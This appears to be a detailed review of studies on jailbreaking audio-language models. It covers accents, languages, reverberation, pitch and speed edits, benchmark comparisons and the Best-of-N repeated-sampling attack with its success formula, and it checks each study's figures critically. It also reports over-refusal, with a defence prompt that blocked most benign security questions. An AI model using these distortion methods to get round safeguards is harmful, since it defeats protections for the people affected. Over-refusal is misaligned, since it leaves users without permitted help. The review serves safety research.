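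The targets were five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Ultravox. Roh and colleagues chose them because they had refused about 95% or more of spoken harmful requests in an earlier test. All five build on some version of Whisper. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Roh and colleagues assumed the attacker was a user with black-box access who submits audio files.

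### Undistorted speech in six languages

The table shows the average attack success rate across the five models, in per cent, for undistorted speech and for the same requests in writing.

| Language | Spoken | Typed | Spoken ÷ typed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.02 | 2.38 | 0.8 |
| French | 4.79 | 3.53 | 1.4 |
| German | 12.31 | 3.92 | 3.1 |
| Italian | 6.54 | 4.07 | 1.6 |
| Portuguese | 6.29 | 6.13 | 1.0 |
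| Spanish | 5.44 | 3.15 | 1.7 |
| Average | 6.23 | 3.86 | 1.6 |

In German, spoken attacks succeeded 3.1 times as often as typed ones. The paper's abstract reports this ratio for multilingual attacks, but the ratio of the average success rates for speech and typing is 1.6, or 1.3 without German. In English, typed attacks succeeded slightly more often than spoken ones, by fewer than two requests in 520.

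German speech had the highest rate of unsafe answers on four of the five models and tied with Portuguese on Qwen2-Audio, so a quirk of one model can't explain the result. The translation can't fully explain it either, because typed German produced few unsafe answers. The German voices might be responsible, but the experiment used one synthesiser with two voices per language, too few to separate the effect of a language from that of its voices.

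Roh and colleagues blame text-only safety training, but that would also predict a gap in English, and there was none.

### Accents or faulty synthesis?

Natural accents had almost no effect. They averaged 2.54%, close to the 2.02% for American English. Synthetic accents averaged 11.42%, with the highest rates for the voices trained on Japanese (19.33%) and Arabic (18.65%). (The seven synthetic accents in the results in fact average 12.8%. The dataset counts eight, so the published average may include one that the results leave out.)

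The gap between 2.54% and 11.42% is weak evidence about people who speak English with an accent. A synthesiser trained on Japanese may mispronounce English spelling in ways that no Japanese person who has learned English would. No accent appears in both groups, so readers cannot compare a natural Japanese accent with a synthetic one. The paper also gives no word error rates for the synthetic accents, which would show whether the speech was intelligible. The voice trained on Chinese scored only 2.78%, about the same as the natural accents, though it should have scored higher if a foreign accent were enough to weaken refusals.

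Recordings of real people also suggest that the synthesis was at fault. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) had people read harmful material aloud and compared native with non-native speakers of English. The difference was negligible or not statistically significant for five of eight models. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were harmless but irrelevant, probably because it had misunderstood them. The English part had only 18 participants, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

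Accent may still affect how helpful an answer is. In head-to-head comparisons in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers to speech with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. A second ranking method showed no significant differences. Both methods measured helpfulness, not refusals.

### The effect of distortion

The next table shows the attack success rate and word error rate for each effect, in per cent. The success rates are averages of the figures for individual models, because the paper's column of averages gives the rise in success rate, not the rate itself, for most languages.

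| Effect | Success, English | Success, five other languages | Word errors, English | Word errors, five other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 7.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Guitar reverberation | 17.6 | 36.8 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| Room reverberation | 27.7 | 29.9 | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Railway reverberation | 28.4 | 28.4 | 47.6 | 75.9 |
| Echo | 2.5 | 21.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Whisper effect | 2.2 | unreliable | 9.2 | 10.3 |

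Reverberation also nearly removed the difference between the two groups of accents. With the guitar setting, natural accents reached 35.39% and synthetic ones 34.74%. The largest rise in the experiment came from adding room reverberation to the Kenyan voice. MERaLiON gave unsafe answers to 16 of the 400 undistorted requests and 245 of the distorted ones, a rise of 57.25 percentage points.

The whisper figures for languages other than English look like copying errors. For Spanish, four of the five models have the same rate, to two decimal places, under the whisper effect as under railway reverberation. Ultravox's German rate of 47.79%, which Roh and colleagues highlight as a dramatic rise caused by whispering, is identical to its rate under guitar reverberation. A few echo and reverberation figures also appear more than once, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

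### Persuaded or misheard?

A model that mishears a harmful request may answer a different, harmless question. It may also miss the word that would have triggered a refusal but understand the rest and help with the request. Only the second outcome is a jailbreak, but a judge may be unable to tell the two apart when the answer is strange.

The record rise of 57.25 points is suspect because the word error rate was 101% when Roh and colleagues used a large version of Whisper to transcribe the Kenyan recordings with room reverberation. Each natural accent had only one voice, and the Kenyan one was unusually hard to transcribe. Even with a mild echo, its word error rate was 25.9%, compared with about 10% to 12% for the other five.

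A recogniser that gets stuck repeating itself on a few files can push the average word error rate above 100% even if most of the recordings are intelligible. The same voice with the whisper effect had a word error rate of 346%, yet its attack success rate rose by only about one percentage point. More word errors also don't always go with more unsafe answers. Of the three kinds of reverberation, the guitar setting caused the fewest word errors but had the highest average success rate.

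The echo results are the best evidence that distortion weakens refusals. Whisper transcribed echoed speech about as well in the other languages as in English, but the attack success rate was 2.5% in English and about 21% in the other languages. On Qwen2-Audio, echo raised the rate for Spanish from 7.4% to 24.3%, although Whisper got only 5.3% of the Spanish words wrong. An audio-language model may understand less than a speech recogniser does, so mishearing could still explain these results, but this is less likely than for the reverberation results.

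Savoldi and colleagues found a related effect with harmful requests that models could not mishear, because they were given in writing. Each request came with a short clip of silence or background noise. Open models generally gave more unsafe or borderline answers than to the text alone. The increase was up to 20 points for Voxtral, a model from the French company Mistral, while Qwen3-Omni showed an increase with only one kind of clip. If a silent clip can make a model less likely to refuse, an echo could too, even when it doesn't obscure any words.

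In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Roh and colleagues respond to the objection that the distorted speech was unintelligible by saying that the models correctly answered 67.4% of spoken commonsense questions "even with perturbations". But their paper presents these scores as results on clean questions and lists no distortion beside them. The 67.4% average also includes English, at 90.4%. The average for the other five languages was 62.8%, so the models got more than a third of the questions in those languages wrong.

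The paper's second reply is that a model which had not understood a request would give an off-topic answer, and that Llama Guard would label it safe. One of the paper's examples contradicts this. Qwen2-Audio received an Italian request, with guitar reverberation, for a false news story that would cause panic, and it wrote an article about new cards in a computer game. The model seems to have understood that the user wanted an article but not what made the request harmful. Llama Guard labelled the answer unsafe, and the answer counted as a successful attack.

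The team had people read 50 answers to echoed speech in each of five languages, and they found that the judge, Llama Guard, had wrongly flagged 1.6% of them. This makes the echo results more credible, but it doesn't validate the judge for reverberation, which garbled the speech far more. The published figures don't show how many of MERaLiON's 245 unsafe answers contained real help with something harmful. Aloufi and colleagues reduce this problem in their own tests by checking that a model has understood a spoken request before they score the safety of its answer.

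### The defence prompt

Roh and colleagues tried one defence, a set of written instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests, with three examples of good refusals. They translated the instructions into the language of the request and tested them on German and Italian speech with guitar reverberation. DiVA does not accept such instructions, so the table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for the other four models.

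| Model | German, no defence | German, defence | Italian, no defence | Italian, defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MERaLiON | 44.71 | 30.48 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 22.88 | 25.38 | 47.12 | 48.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.79 | 52.31 | 50.19 | 44.33 |
| Ultravox | 47.79 | 30.38 | 39.33 | 19.42 |

The instructions helped MERaLiON and Ultravox considerably and Qwen2-Audio a little, while MiniCPM-o-2.6 became slightly worse. Even MERaLiON's 18.75% in Italian is well above the 10.1% it had for undistorted Italian speech without a defence. If some of the unsafe labels belong to misheard requests, instructions to refuse harmful requests could not have removed those labels.

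The team reports in its slides that the defence changed accuracy on safe English commonsense questions by less than 2%. These questions are an easy test because they don't resemble anything a model should refuse. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tried a different defence prompt on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as how security testers examine a company's network. The prompt reduced GPT-4o's compliance with these requests from 83.8% to 8.3%.

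### Human voices and newer models

RedVox comes closest to repeating the language test with human speakers. Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 researchers to record material in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Half agreed to the release of their recordings, and the main results use those 26 voices. Each participant read aloud a harmful statement or request, which was followed by a short written question. GPT-5.5 judged the answers and used a separate label, "safe by accident", for harmless answers from models that had misunderstood.

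Across the eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Every model showed this gap, except Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. Voxtral had the widest gap, with up to 28% of its answers unsafe in Spanish and French, about 15 points more than in English. The commercial models gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident.

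This supports the claim that models refuse less reliably outside English, using newer models and a judge that separates misunderstanding from refusal. It is weaker evidence that speech is especially vulnerable, because about three quarters of the test items put the harmful content in writing and used the audio only as a distraction. The gap between languages therefore partly reflects how the models handle text. A lack of safety testing in other languages may also contribute to the gap. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 speech models and found that only three came with any report of safety tests beyond English.

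None of this confirms the large effects of reverberation. RedVox used ordinary recordings for its spoken requests, and SpeechJBB used clean synthetic speech.

### Mixed languages

Bilingual people often switch languages within a sentence. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested whether this makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, in five European languages and ten two-language mixtures. One synthetic voice read the requests to nine models, and native speakers checked the texts and recordings. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (off-topic answers) and jailbreaks.

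The attack success rate averaged 16.39% for requests in one language, 17.01% for English mixed with another language, and 20.92% for mixtures without English. The rate for some models changed much more than the average. GPT-4o's rose from 6.8% in one language to 16.8% in mixtures without English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. SALMONN's fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

Mixing may not have caused the rise. The figure for single languages includes English, which usually had the lowest success rate, whereas the mixtures with the highest rate contain no English. It would be fairer to compare a mixture of German and Italian with German alone and Italian alone.

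Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't explain the rise in jailbreaks, since a model that hasn't understood a request can't give relevant harmful help. In their tests, the models carried out 70.9% of harmless requests in one language, but only 55.7% of those in mixtures without English. The models therefore understood the mixtures less well, which on its own should have made jailbreaks rarer.

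The argument depends on the judge, GPT-4.1, telling deflections from jailbreaks. Refusals fell by 11.8 points between single languages and mixtures without English, with deflections accounting for 7.3 points and jailbreaks for only 4.5. Two people who rechecked a sample of answers almost never confused a refusal with a jailbreak, but in 23 of 120 comparisons they called an answer a deflection where GPT-4.1 had called it a jailbreak. Voxtral is the clearest case of a model that understood harmful requests and still helped with them. It carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests in mixtures without English and gave harmful help on 49.8% of the harmful ones.

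### Languages with less training data

The six languages in Multi-AudioJail all have plenty of written and spoken training data. Several 2026 studies tested low-resource languages, which have much less. Those studies used typed requests, so they show how language affects refusals when errors in speech recognition play no part.

Poor translation can make models look safer in these languages than they are. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Kiswahili. When native speakers took over from automated testing, the average jailbreak rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to better language, but the speakers' ability to adapt to the models' replies may also have contributed. Multi-AudioJail relied on machine translation, so it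 may also have understated some risks.

Poor comprehension can also hide unsafe behaviour. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. A separate check of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from these models that the judge had labelled not harmful found that only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were off-topic or unusable. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, therefore recommends reporting jailbreaks and deflections together. Counted separately, they showed no clear relation to how much data a language has, but together they were more common in languages with less data.

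Not every recent model refuses less in these languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents over several turns in seven languages and found no clear difference between the languages for GPT-5.1. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu than in English, apparently because it used tools less well in those languages.

Refusals can also differ between languages when a request is harmless. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 mistakenly refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people in English but none of the same prompts in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. The study suggests that GPT-5.2 reacts more to particular English words than to the meaning of a request.

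## Jailbreak-AudioBench and other standard tests that edit the sound of a request

The experiments on emotion, accent and echo used different requests, voices and judges, so their results can't show whether an angry voice is more dangerous than an echo. A standard test applies many edits to the same requests and scores every model in the same way. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test with 20 edits. The attacker is a user who submits an altered recording of a harmful request to try to get the model to comply.

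### From a written request to 20 edited recordings

Cheng and colleagues collected 4,700 written questions from four existing sets, including AdvBench, though the numbers they give for the four sets add up to only 4,430. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the questions into 2,497 explicit ones, which pose an obvious threat, and 2,203 implicit ones, whose threat is less obvious. A Google speech synthesiser read them all aloud. Software then made 20 altered versions of each recording, grouped into seven families.

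| Family | Versions | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis | 3 | Makes the opening of the recording louder |
| Speed | 2 | Slows down or speeds up the speech without changing its pitch |
| Intonation | 3 | Cuts the recording into equal parts and raises the pitch further in each part |
| Tone | 4 | Raises or lowers the pitch of the whole recording |
| Background noise | 3 | Adds a crowd, machinery or white noise (a steady hiss) |
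| Accent | 3 | Converts the voice to that of Kanye West, Donald Trump or Lucy Liu |
| Emotion | 2 | Adds laughter or screaming |

The pitch edits work in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano. A shift of *p* semitones multiplies every frequency in the voice by 2^(*p*/12), so a shift of 12 semitones doubles every frequency. The intonation edits split the recording into parts of equal length and raise the pitch in steps from one part to the next, so a step can fall in the middle of a word.

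The accent and emotion families have misleading names. All three celebrities in the accent edits are American, so these edits mostly test a change of voice. The emotion edits add a laugh or a scream, but they may also change the voice, because a second synthesiser generates the speech from a transcript. Unlike the studies of emotion, they don't test an angry or frightened reading of the same words.

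The loudness of the noise is also uncertain. The paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB, which would make the noise a thousand times as powerful as the speech and drown it out. Cheng and colleagues probably meant +30 dB, which would make the noise faint, at a thousandth of the power of the speech.

### Which edits changed the answers

The team tested eight open models and GPT-4o-Audio, taking one answer per recording. Like Roh and colleagues, they used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer harmful and the answer was more than 50 words long. The length rule was meant to exclude replies that agree to help and then stop. To save money, the team tested GPT-4o-Audio on only 262 of the explicit requests and 237 of the implicit ones.

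For the explicit requests, the next table shows the attack success rate for unedited speech (in per cent) and the largest rise and fall that any single edit caused (in percentage points).

| Model | Unedited | Largest rise | Largest fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLSP | 47.5 | 4.0 (laughter) | 13.6 (climbing pitch) |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | 0.2 (faster) | 13.6 (higher pitch) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | 1.1 (faster) | 7.7 (crowd noise) |
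| SALMONN 7B | 31.4 | 21.4 (louder opening) | 27.6 (climbing pitch) |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3 | 28.6 (machine noise) | 22.9 (faster) |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | 5.6 (climbing pitch) | 0.5 (faster) |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | 5.5 (screaming) | 2.2 (machine noise) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | 7.9 (higher pitch; West's voice) | 8.1 (screaming) |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | 1.5 (three different edits) | 0.4 (laughter; screaming) |

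SALMONN was by far the most sensitive. Machine noise nearly doubled the success rate on the 13B version, to 59.9%, and a louder opening raised the rate on both versions by 14 to 21 points. But the two versions often reacted differently to the same edit. All three climbing-pitch edits cut the rate on the 7B version by at least 25 points, while on the 13B version one lowered it by a point and the other two raised it. Faster speech raised the rate by 14.3 points on the 7B version and lowered it by 22.9 points on the 13B version. The 14.3-point rise may be a misprint, because the same edit lowered the 7B version's rate on implicit requests.

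On Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, 19 of the 20 edits made attacks less successful. Lowering the pitch modestly had little effect, changing the success rate by more than 2.6 points only on SALMONN 13B. For implicit requests, no edit changed the rate by more than 3.6 points on any model except SALMONN.

GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to two of the 262 explicit requests without edits and to no more than six with any single edit. These numbers are too small to rank the edits. Three volunteers read the answers to the unedited recordings and counted three, five and six harmful ones, where Llama Guard had counted two. Disagreement about what counts as harmful can therefore change the count as much as the strongest edit did.

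### Why SALMONN may react so strongly

Cheng and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of three models. In all three, the audio encoder's vectors grouped the recordings by edit, so noisy requests lay near other noisy requests whatever their words. By the eighth layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, the vectors were grouped by meaning instead. In SALMONN 7B they were still grouped by edit in the last layer, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 was in between. The team concludes that robust models learn to cancel out the edit. That is plausible, but a pattern in three models can't establish that this is what makes a model robust.

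Another possible explanation has little to do with safety. In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that SALMONN wasn't trained on replying to a speaker. In their tests, it sometimes transcribed the recording, sometimes described it and sometimes guessed at the speaker's mood. An edit that made SALMONN answer a request instead of transcribing it would raise the attack success rate even if the model wouldn't have refused the unedited request. Cheng and colleagues don't report refusals separately, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

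### Thirty-two versions of each request

The team then made 32 versions of each of the 262 explicit requests by combining edits to voice or emotion, emphasis, speed and noise. They counted a request as successful if any of its versions worked.

| Model | Unedited, one attempt (%) | Any of 32 versions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLSP | 48.1 | 87.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 12.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3 | 48.8 |
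| SALMONN 7B | 31.6 | 85.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.4 | 47.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 16.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | 8.4 |

These rises are much larger than those from single edits, but they compare 32 attempts with one. If each attempt on VITA-1.5 had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the rate for unedited speech, the chance that at least one of 32 would succeed would be 1 − 0.966³², or about 67%, more than the 47.7% the team observed. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests fail every time. Still, the result shows only that a user who keeps trying variations can succeed with many more requests than the single-edit results suggest, not that a combination of edits is more dangerous than an unedited recording on any one attempt.

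### Three comparable tests

Chat-Audio Attacks, by Yang and colleagues, uses only harmless requests and tests whether edits to the sound make the answers worse. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AJailBench, which starts from wording that already works as a jailbreak and searches for edits that make it more effective. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared eight attacks, one of which uses most of the same edits as Jailbreak-AudioBench.

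| | Jailbreak-AudioBench | AJailBench | JALMBench | Chat-Audio Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of requests | 4,700 harmful questions from four collections | 1,495 written jailbreaks from papers, online posts and automatic tools | 246 harmful requests from four collections | 360 harmless lines from television and a speech collection |
| Voices | Synthetic | Synthetic, 118 voices | Synthetic, plus six human readers | Synthetic |
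| Edits | 20 in seven families | Seven kinds, chosen by search | 18 from Jailbreak-AudioBench, plus seven other attacks | Wording, emotion, audible noise, inaudible sound |
| Languages | English | English, four accents | English and nine others | English |
| Models | 9 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 and a minimum length | List of refusal phrases; GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, five people and text comparison |
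| Main result | Large effects on SALMONN, small ones on most others | Fewer refusals, but also fewer harmful answers | Edits raised the average success rate from 22.1% to 54.2% | Noise made answers worse |

The rise in attack success looks much larger in JALMBench than in Jailbreak-AudioBench, although the edits are nearly the same. This is probably because Peng and colleagues made 18 versions of each request and appear to have counted an attack as successful if any version worked. Their success rate on SpeechGPT rose from 20.7% to 69.5%, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that almost every edit lowered the rate when used on its own. The rate on GPT-4o-Audio again changed little, from 3.3% to 5.7%.

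### Fewer refusals, but worse answers

Like the reverberation in Multi-AudioJail, the edits in AJailBench may have reduced refusals by making requests harder to understand.

Song and colleagues used a search that adjusted the type and strength of the edits. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with a list of standard refusals, and the search moved towards edits that made the answer less like a refusal. The edits included changes in loudness, pitch and speed, brief cuts, fades, natural noise and a tone too high or too low for people to hear.

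The team also tried to make sure that the request kept its meaning. Three students rated recordings with up to 15 rounds of edits and found most of them hard to understand after 13. The team then used Whisper to transcribe the recordings before and after 13 rounds, and set the average similarity between the two transcripts as the minimum for an edited recording. This standard is lenient because it is based on speech that people struggled to follow. The team made it stricter in practice by stopping at 10 rounds and checking the edited recordings by hand.

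The table shows two measures of attack success for each model, in per cent. The first is the share of answers with no refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". The second is the share that GPT-4o judged to violate a content policy. The OpenAI model in the table is GPT-4o mini, although the paper usually calls it GPT-4o.

| Model | No refusal phrase, unedited | No refusal phrase, edited | Policy violation, unedited | Policy violation, edited |
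| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALMONN | 35.6 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 | 52.6 | 66.4 | 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 24.9 |

The edits helped the attacker on all five models by the first measure but hurt the attacker by the second. GPT-4o also rated the answers to edited speech as less relevant to the request for every model. Song and colleagues conclude that the edits weaken safety. A simpler reading is that the models misheard more, so they refused less but also gave less of what the attacker wanted. The rise in the first measure is unsurprising because the search was designed to remove refusals. Gemini's results best support the team's view, since its policy violations barely fell and its average harmfulness score rose from 3.08 to 3.43 out of 5.

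The figures for unedited requests vary within the paper. For SALMONN, the share of answers without a refusal phrase is 35.6% in this comparison and 13.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Chat-Audio Attacks uses harmless remarks, which a model has no reason to refuse, so it measures the loss of understanding directly. GPT-4o rated how well each answer suited the original remark on a scale from 1 to 5. Its own answers averaged 4.45 for unedited speech and 4.35 when the voice had the opposite emotion, but only 2.57 when the recording included natural noise such as wind or birdsong. Five students who rated the answers also found that audible noise did more damage than emotion. Yang and colleagues had adjusted the noise so that people could still hear the speaker clearly.

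This makes GPT-4o's low attack success rate under noise in Jailbreak-AudioBench harder to interpret, because the model may partly be failing to recognize the words. The two tests used different recordings and probably different noise levels, so comparing them can't show how much this lowers the rate. A better test would add the same noise to harmless requests and count how many the model still carries out.

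Even sounds outside the range of human hearing affected the answers. GPT-4o's average fell to 2.70 with an ultrasonic tone and 3.02 with a very low one. Yang and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, but the cause may be how software prepares the file. Audio with 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. Software that converts a recording to that rate should first filter out anything higher. If it doesn't, an ultrasonic tone reappears as a false, lower tone that can interfere with speech. The team also deliberately made the inaudible tones loud. The paper doesn't say which explanation applies. The tone was already in the file, unlike in DolphinAttack, where a microphone turned ultrasound into a voice command.

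### Do synthetic voices give the right answer?

Cheng and colleagues concede that a synthesiser doesn't reproduce the natural variation in human speech, and they plan to add human recordings. Peng and colleagues already have recordings of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and white American), reading all 246 requests. The average attack success rate was 21.5% for the human recordings and 22.1% for the standard synthetic voice. Three other synthesisers gave between 21.9% and 22.8%. The gap between the human recordings and the standard voice was largest on SALMONN, at 5.1 percentage points.

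This is good evidence that synthetic speech is an adequate substitute for a person reading a request plainly. It is weaker evidence for edited or emotional speech, because the six volunteers recorded the requests without any of the edits and synthesisers are more likely to produce odd sounds in such speech. Averaging over the volunteers could also hide differences between individual speakers.

Accents had little effect on the average success rate, which was 22.1% with a synthetic British accent, 24.5% with an Indian one and 23.8% with an Australian one. The paper's introduction says that non-American accents tend to raise the success rate, while its detailed analysis says that accents hardly matter. The averages support the detailed analysis, but the rates for some models changed a lot. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% to about 40% with each of the three accents, and SALMONN's fell from 38.6%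 to 19.1% with the British one.

Unlike in Multi-AudioJail and RedVox, the average rate was lower in all nine other languages than in English, ranging from 18.9% in Chinese to 6.5% in Russian. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in these languages. Several of the models probably couldn't follow the requests, and the judge's scale has no separate label for answers that are harmless because the model misunderstood. Qwen2-Audio, which was trained on more languages than most of the others, was consistent with the earlier studies. Its rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese and 20.3% in German.

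### Speech compared with typing

JALMBench also gives each request in writing. The average attack success rate was 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones, and the paper presents this as evidence that speech is riskier. Two models account for most of the difference. LLaMA-Omni went from 9.6% typed to 58.9% spoken, and VITA-1.0 from 12.6% to 41.5%. Two others, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave far fewer harmful answers to speech than to text, which Peng and colleagues attribute to their poor grasp of audio. The remaining eight averaged 12.1% for typed requests and 13.7% for spoken ones. Adding speech to a language model can therefore greatly weaken its ability to refuse, but it didn't in most of these models.

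Peng and colleagues argue that discrete audio tokens preserve safety training better than continuous features. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens and had nearly equal rates for typed and spoken requests, at 18.7% and 19.5%. Elsewhere the paper gives the spoken rate as 26.4%, which would make the gap almost eight points. Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous features, had a gap of only 0.4 points. The twelve models also differ in size and training, so the test can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

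### The choice of requests and judge

Three research teams read plain harmful requests to the same models in a synthetic voice and got different attack success rates, which suggests that the rate is not a fixed property of a model. The table shows the rates in per cent. The last column comes from the study of six emotions.

| Model | Cheng and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
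| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 72.9 |

Qwen2-Audio's result varied by 15 points depending on the test, about twice the largest change from any edit in Jailbreak-AudioBench. The models' ranking also varied, with SpeechGPT looking slightly safer than Qwen2-Audio in the first column and much less safe in the other two. The teams used different requests, and a collection with more borderline questions gets more answers. They also used different criteria for what counts as a harmful answer.

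Each team checked its automated judge against people. In JALMBench, GPT-4o and the human readers almost always agreed on a sample of 180 answers, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged only three. In AJailBench, GPT-4o found more policy violations than people did on all four models checked, for example 35.0% against 29.0% for GPT-4o mini. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, by contrast, Llama Guard found fewer harmful answers than any of the three volunteers. Those volunteers saw only answers to unedited recordings, so nobody checked how well Llama Guard judges the strange answers that distorted speech can produce.

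### Averages and worst cases

A developer can play a fixed set of recordings to two versions of a model to see whether an update made it less safe, or to different models to see which are sensitive to noise and which to pitch. However, the result is an average over the edits the designers chose, while an attacker needs only one edit that works.

The average for each edit also doesn't show how many requests are at risk overall. If each of 20 edits breaks 5% of requests, the total at risk could be anywhere from 5%, if they all break the same requests, to 100%, if each breaks different ones. On VITA-1.5, no single edit took the attack success rate above 9.3%, but 32 combined versions broke almost half the requests.

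A published dataset also stays the same however a new model responds. An attacker can listen to the reply, keep what helped and change the rest, as the search by Song and colleagues did while choosing edits for their dataset. Even without adapting, an attacker can succeed far more often by making many attempts. In JALMBench, the 18 fixed edits succeeded on 5.7% of requests to GPT-4o-Audio, while Best-of-N, which makes hundreds of random variations of each recording, succeeded on 65.4%.

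In all four tests, the models received digital files. This matches a user uploading audio through a developer's programming interface, but not a person speaking to a phone or a bystander playing sound over the air. The commercial models in the three jailbreak tests are also old by now, the newest being versions of GPT-4o's audio model from December 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. RedVox covered more recent models but did not edit the sound of the requests.

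## Best-of-N and repeated tries with random changes to the voice

After a refusal, a user can alter the recording slightly and send it again. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in JALMBench, automates this. A program makes a random change to the recording, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a judge model. It repeats these steps until the judge labels an answer harmful or the program reaches its limit of *N* attempts. The attack needs only black-box access, and it does not use the results of failed attempts to choose the next change.

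The attack works because a model that nearly always refuses a request may still answer one version of it. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a tester who sends the request 100 times will almost certainly see only refusals, but an attacker who makes 7,200 attempts has a 51% chance of getting a harmful answer.

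### Audio results from 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that they found the attack while testing audio-language models that had resisted simpler attacks. No single edit to the sound had raised the attack success rate by more than about 5 percentage points, so they combined random changes in speed, pitch and volume with background speech, noise and music. They used recordings of people reading 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and allowed up to 7,200 attempts per request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team read every one it flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

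The attack succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% to GPT-4o Realtime and 87% to the open model DiVA. These models date from 2024, and the team switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, so the rates are not estimates for current products.

Some of this success came from chance. Chat models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same recording can be refused once and answered the next time. To measure this, the team also sent unaltered recordings 500 times each. Over 500 attempts, randomly changed recordings succeeded on 3 times as many requests as unaltered ones with GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

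However, the successful recordings were unreliable. When the team sent them again unchanged, they produced harmful answers only 15% of the time on average, and the median on Gemini 1.5 Flash was about 2%. The changes also transferred poorly between requests, as none of 480 random combinations worked on more than 4% of the requests to either Gemini model. An attacker therefore can't count on reusing or sharing a working recording, and a developer can't stop the attack by blocking one kind of sound.

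### The scaling curve

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts roughly as a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the type of input. If *b* were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A rate of 50% would rise to 71%, and another tenfold increase in attempts would raise it only to 84%.

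Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 7,200. For audio, the predictions were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points and tended to be too low for the models that the attack broke most often. The team suggests that the attack may eventually succeed on any request. A good fit up to 7,200 attempts doesn't show this, because any curve of this form approaches 100% as *N* grows.

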